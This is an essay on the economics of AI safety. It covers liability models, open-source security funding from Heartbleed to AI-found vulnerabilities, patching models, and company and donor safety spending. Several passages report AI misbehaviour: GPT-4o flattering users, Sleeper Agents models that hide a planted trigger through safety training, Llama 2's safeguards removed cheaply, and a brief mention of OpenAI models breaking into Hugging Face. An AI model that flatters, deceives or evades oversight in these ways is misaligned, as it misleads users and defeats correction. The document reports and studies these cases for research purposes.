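Fines on the agencies make the chatbots safer without changing what the provider does. As long as the agencies are still training, the provider's work is worth only what it saves them on training, however expensive accidents become. Subsidising the agencies lowers the price of the training that the provider's work replaces, which can make the provider do less, and in the example it stops safety training altogether.

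A subsidy to the provider can raise its training to the level that is best for the industry. Tsoy suggests that a government could recover part of the subsidy by taxing the companies that benefit.

Tsoy examines a version of the model in which the provider and each firm negotiate the fee and the firm's training together. In this version, making the provider share the firms' existing liability leaves everyone's profits and training unchanged, because the provider charges more to cover its new liability. Adding liability beyond what the firms already bear can increase training, but it also makes the AI less profitable.

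### How a weak rule could backfire

None of these standards makes the chatbots less safe in Tsoy's model. But Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, used a model with one provider and one firm and concluded that weak regulation can reduce safety.

In the paper's simplest example, revenue equals the safety of the finished product, and the provider and the firm each bear a cost equal to the square of the safety they add. If they split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5, and earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875. If the provider added nothing, it would save 0.0625, but its half of the revenue would fall from 0.25 to 0.125 because the firm would still add only 0.25.

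Now suppose a law requires the firm's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below its current level. The provider can add no safety and leave the firm to supply all 0.49. The provider then earns 0.245, more than before, while the firm's profit falls to about 0.005, barely enough to keep it in business. The product is less safe than it was without the law. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, so safety could fall by almost a quarter.

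Laufer has compared such a law to one that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks (Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*).

In the same example, stronger rules for both companies can help everyone. If the rules require a safety level of 0.5 from the provider and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Neither company would do this voluntarily, because each pays the full cost of its own work but gets only half of the revenue. The rules let each company rely on the other to do its part.

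In the final version of their paper, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) find that rules that apply only to the provider never reduce safety. When they simulated companies that could also negotiate how to split the revenue, only a narrow range of rules reduced safety, and the reduction was modest. A wider range of rules made both companies better off.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain seems especially important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on how to split revenue before the provider does any work, so the provider keeps its share even if it leaves all the safety work to the firm. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate a fee after the provider's work is finished, so a provider that has done less work receives a smaller fee. A long-term revenue-sharing deal would therefore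 be more likely to backfire than a fee negotiated once the AI is finished.

### What the models leave out

Tsoy's firms can see how much safety training the provider has done, so the calculation is probably optimistic about safeguards that customers can't check.

The eight agencies are also identical, whereas real customers range from travel agencies to hospitals. These differences may matter less here than in Spence's argument about a single price, because this provider negotiates with each firm separately and can charge a hospital more. But many smaller firms pay the list price.

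Tsoy expects several providers to charge lower fees but do the same amount of safety training, provided that firms can't easily switch. That seems right only if each provider keeps as many customers as before. If two providers split the eight agencies equally, each would have only four fees to raise, and the formula gives (4 × 0.5 × 0.5)² = 1, which means no safety training beyond the basic AI. But Laufer and colleagues suggest that competition could discourage providers from cutting back on safety, because firms would prefer a provider that had invested enough in it.

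Neither model uses measured data. The values of φ and ρ in the example are invented, so the 25% figure illustrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate how far any real provider falls short.

Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors that become steadily rarer with more training, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, but not catastrophes. Its optimal level of training maximizes only the companies' profits. Travellers who follow a chatbot's bad advice may suffer losses that no agency has to cover, and the model omits third parties such as Hugging Face.

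## Who pays for patches that only fix flaws

Long before anyone sold AI models, software companies had to decide how much to spend on security patches and other work customers can't see. The best-documented case is free software that much of the internet relied on and almost nobody paid to maintain.

### Why companies ship first and fix later

A carmaker that discovers a fault after launch has to repair every car it has sold, but a software company can write one patch and send it to everyone. Suppose each earns an extra $1 million by skipping three months of testing, then has to fix a fault in 10,000 copies of its product. If each car costs $300 to repair, the carmaker spends $3 million and ends up $2 million worse off. If the patch costs $300,000 to write and almost nothing to distribute, the software company ends up about $700,000 better off.

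*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models this choice mathematically. Because a patch costs the same however many customers receive it, a software company has a reason to release a buggier product early and fix it once the market has grown. In the model, a software monopolist ships with more bugs than a monopolist selling physical goods at similar costs, but spends more on support afterwards. A 2003 version of the paper by Arora and colleagues adds a second firm and finds that the firm with the more valuable product ships earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, then invests more in patching.

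Customers get to use a product sooner when it ships early, so early release isn't necessarily bad for them. In the model, a software monopolist ships later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. But if the bugs also harm people who never bought the software, the best release date could be later than the one the company chooses.

Attackers often take over people's computers and use them against somebody else, for example by flooding a website with traffic from thousands of hijacked machines. Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that computer users might happily spend $100 on software to protect themselves, but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop their machines being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. The owner of an unpatched computer avoids the trouble of updating it, while strangers bear part of the risk.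 Anderson and Moore compare this externality to air pollution.

### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free software library that encrypts internet connections. In April 2014 researchers disclosed a flaw in it, called Heartbleed, that let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys. The faulty code was public, but about two years passed before anyone reported the problem.

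Banks, phone makers and governments all used OpenSSL, yet donations came to only about $2,000 a year. ACM Queue estimated that this would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time, for a codebase of more than half a million lines. Steve Marquess, who handled the OpenSSL Software Foundation's money, wrote soon after the Heartbleed flaw was disclosed that the foundation had never taken in more than $1 million in a year. Only one member of the OpenSSL team had no other full-time job.

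Most of the foundation's income came from companies that hired its programmers for particular jobs, such as adding a feature or adapting the code to unusual equipment. Marquess said these contracts almost never paid for reviewing old code or improving its security. US Defense Department agencies had spent substantial sums to have OpenSSL certified under a government encryption standard, but he said the certification did nothing for the software's overall quality. So OpenSSL's richest users paid for what they needed themselves and left the upkeep that benefited everyone to a few overworked people.

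The foundation was short of programmers as well as money. So few knew the code well enough that nobody was free to work on about $100,000 in signed contracts.

Heartbleed changed what companies were willing to pay. During the early publicity, about 200 people gave a total of roughly $9,000 in a week. On 24 April, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports shared software, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative with 12 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Each company pledged $100,000 a year for three years, according to Dark Reading's *After Heartbleed, Tech Giants Fund Open Source Security*, for a combined $3.6 million. More companies joined in May, and the total reached $5.4 million, according to Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014).

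OpenSSL's share paid for a security audit and two full-time developers for three years. The sponsors could easily have afforded this before Heartbleed, and they would have benefited from it then too. After Heartbleed, they could see the danger, and their competitors were also paying.

The initiative didn't provide a lasting income. OpenSSL (2023) wrote that it had always regarded the money as a short-term measure, and that its later sponsorships weren't large or steady enough to let it hire anyone. Since 2020 it had relied mainly on selling support contracts. By 2023 it had just over 70 contracts and could pay eight people full time. The OpenSSL Corporation, which now runs the commercial side, ended 2025 with 21 staff and no revenue from donations or sponsorships.

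These contracts work because they offer customers something they can't get for free. A company can buy technical help, or fixes for an old version that OpenSSL no longer maintains for the public. It can also buy the right to use OpenSSL's government certificate under its own name, which helps firms whose customers require certified products. The income helps maintain the free version. This is an encouraging precedent for safety work that a company can bundle with a private service. But the approach depends on having many large customers, and a volunteer maintaining a small library alone could hardly sell enough support to live on.

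### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

In 2001 Anderson used an invented example to explain why attackers had the advantage. Suppose a program has a million bugs and an attacker finds one. Even if the defenders find 100,000, they have only a 10% chance of having found the attacker's bug. He added that by then the defenders would be sending so many reports that the software's maker would have stopped reading them.

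AI has made bugs much cheaper to find, which could help defenders find a larger share of them. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest models to search for flaws. Anthropic also does its own searches of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It publishes a dashboard counting the flaws it has found, reported to the projects' maintainers and seen patched. The figures for May come from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, except the number of candidate flaws, which comes from Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*.

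| | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws still unpatched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched rose from about 6% to 12%, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. Some of the later reports had only just arrived, so neglect doesn't explain the whole backlog.

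An outside count is less favourable. Anthropic also publishes a ledger of each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reviewed it in November and found 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only 15 flaws had been marked as fixed since his September review.

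The difference between 217 and 629 seems to be partly due to record-keeping. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), the September review, reports 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. By either count, maintainers have fixed only a small fraction of what Anthropic has sent them.

Someone has to check each report before fixing anything. Anthropic pays six security firms to check some of them, and the firms have confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. That figure is high partly because it includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports to maintainers without this check. Even at two hours each, assessing them would take one person more than three years of full-time work.

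Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. Maintainers also tend to rate flaws as less serious than Anthropic's model does. Of the flaws both had rated by September, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

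Anthropic attributes the delays to its limited human capacity to check findings (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Its service, OSS Scanner, gives projects that sign up free scans by its strongest models. But according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), the reports go to maintainers unreviewed. The OpenSSL Corporation, which liked the service, has paid staff who can read the reports. An unpaid volunteer may have to spend another month of evenings checking the bugs from a free scan.

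Projects with enough staff can keep up with newly found flaws much better. Mozilla, which employs engineers to work on Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser while testing Anthropic's model. By about the same time, open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down. Staffing doesn't explain the whole difference, because Mozilla's engineers already knew the code and chose when to search it.

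### What companies now offer maintainers

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI to help maintainers handle the large volume of reports. The total is more than twice what the Core Infrastructure Initiative had raised by the end of May 2014, but far more projects need help. Anthropic had also promised the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million* (2026).

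Anthropic made its largest offer in August, when it set up a $35 million fund for open-source security. SecurityWeek reports that the fund consists of credits for using Claude and follows $4 million in direct donations. Maintainers can use the credits to sort reports or draft patches, but not to pay salaries. The credits also probably cost Anthropic less than $35 million, since customers normally pay more to use Claude than it costs to run.

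Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, said in the March announcement that grants alone wouldn't solve the problem. The more promising projects pay people to check bug reports. Alpha-Omega, one of the two Linux Foundation programmes managing the $12.5 million, pays for security engineers to work inside open-source projects, where they confirm which flaws are real and help fix them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies, removes duplicate reports and also writes patches. By June it had produced more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026).

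The companies behind these efforts have their own reasons to help. They run open-source software in their products, and several of them sell the AI tools that produce the reports. But a company can advertise the number of flaws its model has found, while a maintainer's careful repair attracts little attention. Finding flaws may therefore continue to get more money than repairing them, even though finding them is cheap and unrepaired flaws become more dangerous as attackers get the same tools.

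### Patching an AI model

A developer can change an AI product's safety by fixing the ordinary software around the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, or by retraining a filter that checks conversations. It can also rewrite the instructions the model receives before every conversation, which takes hours. Training the model itself further may affect its answers on any subject, so it requires much more testing.

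OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in 2025 shows how hard that testing is. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes, and finished releasing the update to ChatGPT users on 25 April. The updated model flattered people excessively, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published a week later, OpenAI said that its standard tests had generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the model beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway.

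By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was the easiest kind of repair because OpenAI had already tested and used the older model. Restoring an older version wouldn't have fixed a fault that every earlier version shared.

Customers may also object when a developer replaces a model. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which was less sycophantic. After many users complained, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days.

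The main burden on deploying firms is that an update can break a product that worked before. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The June version was more cautious, answering only 5% of a set of sensitive questions, down from 21%. But the share of its programming answers that would run without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because it began putting formatting marks around the code. A firm that fed those answers straight into another program would have had to change its system.

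OpenAI lets firms avoid such surprises by staying on a date-stamped version of a model until OpenAI retires it. A firm can then test a new version before switching, but until it switches, it goes without the new version's safety training. Suppose an update costs the provider $1 million, and 2,000 firms would each have to spend $3,000 on retesting. If the update saved each firm $1,000 and spared the public $10 million in harm, its total benefits would exceed its total costs by $5 million. But each firm would lose $2,000 by switching, so it would stay on the old version as long as it could.

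### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Providers can update hosted AI models without asking users to install anything, an advantage over most older software. Every company that ran a vulnerable copy of OpenSSL had to patch its own servers, whereas OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o for all of ChatGPT in about a day. But easy repairs make it more tempting to release a model first and fix it later, and a patch doesn't undo harm the model has already caused.

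Developers that release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, lose this control completely. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running the old model, and the developer can't recall it or force an update. A safer version reaches only the people who choose to install it, and someone who wants help with a cyberattack won't install it. Users can also remove the safety training. In 2023 Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed it from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping the model's general abilities. Developers therefore have to do most of their safety work before they release the weights, when they know least about how people will misuse the model.

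The comparison is weakest on proof that a flaw exists and that a patch has fixed it. A researcher who finds a software flaw can usually write down the steps that trigger it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists such steps among the details it records for each finding. A maintainer can follow the steps, see the program fail, install the patch and try again. If the program no longer fails, the maintainer has good evidence that the patch fixed the flaw, though it may have introduced a new one.

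A model's tendency to deceive or flatter people may appear only in some conversations, and training against it can hide it instead of removing it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. Training against examples that had provoked bad behaviour taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but kept the fault. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiment doesn't show how often such faults arise by accident.

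Repairs to AI models are harder to fund than repairs to shared software. The sponsors of the Core Infrastructure Initiative all used OpenSSL, so one fix for the Heartbleed flaw worked for all of them, but each AI developer has to repair its own model. A sponsor could also check that OpenSSL had closed a particular hole, but would find it much harder to check that a developer had made a model more honest.

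OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to fix GPT-4o quickly because users were posting examples of its absurd flattery within days. If a model misbehaved only when nobody was likely to notice, users would have no examples to post, and its developer would have less commercial reason to fix it.

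## How much developers and donors spend on safety

When users wouldn't notice a fault, the developer has to fund the repair from its own budget, and outsiders can rarely tell how much of that budget goes to safety. Donors publish more about their grants, so their figures are better, though many are also estimates.

### Why company accounts give no clear answer

A lot of safety work also improves the product, as the reduction in cheating did for Fable 5.1. Suppose a company with a budget of $1 billion a year pays $50 million to people who work only on safety and $200 million to people whose work improves both safety and the product. It could honestly claim to spend either 5% or 25% of its budget on safety.

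Anthropic's share prospectus gives an unusually full account of an AI company's costs, but the breakdown in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* does not list safety spending separately. Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for the computing capacity that trains and runs its models. Safety work uses part of that computing capacity and part of the remaining $5.32 billion, which covers salaries and all other operating expenses.

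Computing costs so much that a small difference in the share spent on safety amounts to a lot of money. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026). If 1% of that went to safety, it would be about $90 million in six months. At 5%, the share Gan assumed for racing labs, it would be about $450 million. These accounts don't show which figure is closer to the actual amount.

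Some costs of safety, such as profit lost to delays, are not recorded as spending. According to The Indian Express, the prospectus disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. If a new model would bring in an extra $100 million of profit a week, a five-week delay would cost the developer $500 million.

A prospectus may also be a poor guide to a company's commitment to safety. In his blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's prospectus plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety because the company wants to sound normal. Investors may see such costs as money taken from their profits, while customers and job applicants may admire them, so the company has reason to stress its sacrifices elsewhere.

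### Counting publications

Publications are easier to count than dollars. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026), an analysis on a personal website, covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 on Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index since 2023. One of Google's AI models used each item's title to estimate the probability that it was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded those probabilities to a yes or no for safety, then fitted a curve for each company to show how its share of safety research had changed.

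Anthropic's share fell steadily, OpenAI's rose, and DeepMind's seemed to improve slightly. The author concluded that people who judged OpenAI and Anthropic only by their current output might rank them equally, despite Anthropic's reputation for caring most about safety.

The author doubts that the count measures effort well, because it gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project. DeepMind's index includes papers that would never make the front page of a company blog, and OpenAI seems to post less readily than Anthropic. Anthropic's decline might mean only that the people who build products such as Claude Code had started writing more. The count also left out a separate website where Anthropic posts many of its alignment papers.

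Secrecy is a larger problem because developers publish safety research more readily than capabilities research, so safety's share of published work can be much higher than its share of all work. Suppose a company runs 100 projects, of which 20 are about safety. If it publishes half of its safety projects and 5% of the rest, it puts out ten safety papers and four others, so safety makes up 71% of its published papers. If it later publishes 20% of the other projects, that share drops to 38%, although nobody has moved to different work.

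### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured to this work over the same four years.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Later that month *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

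That evidence comes from former insiders and unnamed sources, some of whom had fallen out with the company. But OpenAI had never set up a way for outsiders to check the promise, so they had little other evidence.

OpenAI's promise covered only the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so even if OpenAI kept it, the team's share of the total would have shrunk as the company grew. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips then and reserved 20,000 of them for the team. Once it had a million chips, those 20,000 would be only 2%. The wording also didn't make clear whether the team should get its full share every year or have it spread over four years. Any law that required developers to spend a fixed share on safety would have to settle what total the share applies to and over what period.

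The promise also became more expensive to keep as demand for ChatGPT rose. OpenAI gave up revenue on every chip it reserved for the team's research, which customers would never see, because that chip couldn't also train a new product or answer customers' questions.

### What donors give

Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest donor to AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. According to the news site Observer, Tuna has said that companies have strong incentives to make AI powerful but no comparable incentives to make sure people use it safely.

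The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest, compiled figures for the main donors in the summer of 2026. Its author calls many of the figures best guesses.

| Donor | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | The first half of the year, doubled |
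| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | An estimate from its first grants |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Its own plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Its own plan |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | An estimate |

Including several smaller funds, the totals are about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals include some money twice because donors sometimes give through one another.

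The 2025 figures are closer to measurements. Coefficient's $400 million, for instance, is the sum of 226 publicly listed grants and excludes any unlisted ones. Much of the expected growth hadn't yet happened when the bulletin added it up. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives a best guess that donors had given less than $5 billion in total to AI safety by mid-2026.

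Donors lack good projects to fund as well as money. In December 2025, Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that Coefficient had funded dozens of projects over ten years, but that perhaps most of the activities that would help had no significant project working on them. He said this was mainly because funders didn't receive promising applications. His examples of neglected work included policy advice in countries that other groups had overlooked and better model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI model should behave.

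In 2026 Coefficient was putting more effort into designing projects itself and recruiting people to run them. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, this takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications, and Coefficient closed one of its open calls for proposals to make room for it. The bulletin counts 70 Coefficient staff working on AI safety, so each would have to find good uses for about $14 million in a year.

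Funders can distribute money faster through large grants. In 2026 Coefficient committed up to $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit that studies how to align AI with human interests. Observer describes this as Coefficient's biggest grant yet for technical safety research. But relying on a few very large grants also makes the field dependent on a few people's judgement of which research will work.

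### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could eventually give far more than Coefficient. Its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a *New York Times* report on a tax filing. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

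The OpenAI Foundation's past giving was small. It gave away about $7.6 million in 2024, including $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for superalignment research, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). It gave about $41 million in 2025, but nearly all of that went to community organisations.

The Foundation has since made two much larger commitments. In October 2025 it promised $25 billion without a time frame, and in March 2026 it promised $1 billion over the following year, according to *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (WTOP News, 2026). By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news article *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (凤凰网, 2026).

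Most of the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion isn't for making AI models safer. Its website lists three priority programmes: life sciences, civil society and "AI resilience". The money covers life sciences and AI resilience. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the resilience programme, divides it into four parts in *Resilience in the age of AI*: defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, AI's effects on young people, and the safety of the models themselves.

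Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but didn't say how much would go to each part. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million. Money for indoor air cleaning and protective equipment could save many lives in a pandemic, including one that someone caused with AI's help, but it wouldn't make any AI model less likely to deceive its users.

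The Foundation also gives away little compared with what it owns, since $1 billion a year is about 0.6% of its $167 billion. US law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, but it isn't legally a private foundation. Almost all its wealth is a stake in one company, and it had little experience giving away large sums. It would have trouble spending $8 billion a year well when Coefficient already struggles to find enough good projects for $1 billion.

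### Grants, credits and pledges from developers

Developers also support outside researchers. OpenAI launched a safety fellowship in 2026, and Anthropic has a similar programme that gives independent researchers money, mentors and computing power. Anthropic's fellows typically publish what they find, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026). The companies share the benefit of that research with everyone else, but they also get an early look at potential hires.

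Some support comes as credits for the developer's own products. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training AI models, to people studying the safety of models whose weights anyone can download. The company had recently released two such models. Its suggested topics included safeguards that survive attempts to train them away, which would help every developer that releases weights.

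The largest commitment of this kind is harder to value because it isn't in cash. In September 2026 OpenAI promised $1 billion in AI tools, training and technical help to help protect essential US services from cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The tools may be exactly what some hospitals and water companies need, but like Anthropic's credits for open-source maintainers, they probably cost the developer less than their stated value.

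People who own shares in AI companies may eventually give much more than the companies do. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. He also wrote that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had promised to match. The pledges don't commit this money to AI safety, so a founder could fulfill one by paying for malaria nets.

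Staff who pledge shares to charity also gain some power over Anthropic. Mowshowitz explains that employees will hold a special class of shares with votes on certain matters, allocated almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged. If they side with the founders, they can overrule the trust that oversees the company. Some future donors will therefore help govern the company whose share price determines how much they can give.

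### Money that rises and falls with AI companies

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects wealth from AI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. That projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's listing is in doubt because Sam Altman has signalled that the company won't go ahead while safety risks are mounting, the Los Angeles Times reports. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, about twice its previous one, which would roughly double the value of its existing shares.

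Such gains can disappear quickly. A foundation that owns $10 billion in AI shares and gives away 5% of their value each year has $500 million to spend. If the shares fall by 60%, it has $200 million and may have to drop projects it promised to support for several years.

Whether relying on these shares is harmful depends on why they fall. If AI turns out to be less capable than investors hoped, there may be less danger to guard against, and safety researchers can manage with less money. In a boom, when companies are racing, donors have more money just as the need for it grows. But an accident that frightened customers away from AI could eliminate much of the funding for safety research just when people wanted more of that research.

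Donors who own AI shares may have a conflict of interest. Suppose a foundation with $10 billion in AI shares grants $10 million for research into a dangerous flaw, and the findings lead to rules that lower the value of those shares by 1%. The foundation would lose $100 million, ten times the grant.

The leading donors have had ties to Anthropic since its beginning. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype whose money supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021. Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic Ventures also invested. Some of these investors may since have sold or given away their shares.

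Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Redwood was at least funded by someone other than the company it was investigating, whereas auditors are paid by their clients.

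Donors can also fund research without controlling its findings. When OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund set up by the UK's AI Security Institute, it said the money wouldn't influence how the fund chose projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Donors don't always favour their own investments either. Tallinn's funding priorities include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, any of which could reduce Anthropic's profits.

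This reply addresses the concern about biased findings better than the concern about research that never gets funded. A donor that never interferes with a study still decides which studies to pay for. If all the large donors preferred research that helps companies build AI safely, people who think companies shouldn't build it at all might get very little money, even if every funded researcher was free to publish. Tallinn's priorities suggest that donors' views differ, which makes this less likely.

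### How much would be worth spending

Donors' $1.8 billion could be far too little or more than enough, depending on how large the danger is and how much spending can reduce it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to calculate the right amount for the United States. He starts from the roughly $10 million that US government agencies use as the value of preventing one death. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the annual GDP per person of about $85,000.

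Money can't necessarily remove the whole risk, so Jones built a model in which people choose how much to spend, x, to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV

Here y is income, u(y − x) is the benefit people get from consuming what is left, δ(x) is the remaining chance that AI kills everyone, and βV is today's value of the rest of their lives. The risk falls with spending according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

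where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α is how effective the money is. In Jones's main case, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The danger arrives after ten years, and the welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

With these inputs, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The result changes a lot when one input changes.

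| Change to the main case | Recommended share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Preventing a death is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, including risks between zero and 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in about 65%. Only 2% of runs fell in between. This is partly because the first billion dollars is hardly more effective than the tenth in the model, so if the first is worth spending, many more are too.

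In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, called the paper admirably bold. He said its inputs were hugely uncertain but argued that economists shouldn't abandon important problems for lack of data.

The recommended amounts also look too high on Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower each person's chance of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The mismatch arises because the March 2025 version of the model uses ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk, but subtracts only one year of spending from consumption.

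Subtracting all ten years while keeping the other assumptions would change the main result. At a 1% risk, the first dollar spent would bring only about 40 cents of benefit, so the best amount would be zero. Spending would become worthwhile above a risk of about 2.4%, or 0.8% if one future generation counted. At a 5% risk, the best amount would be about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording.

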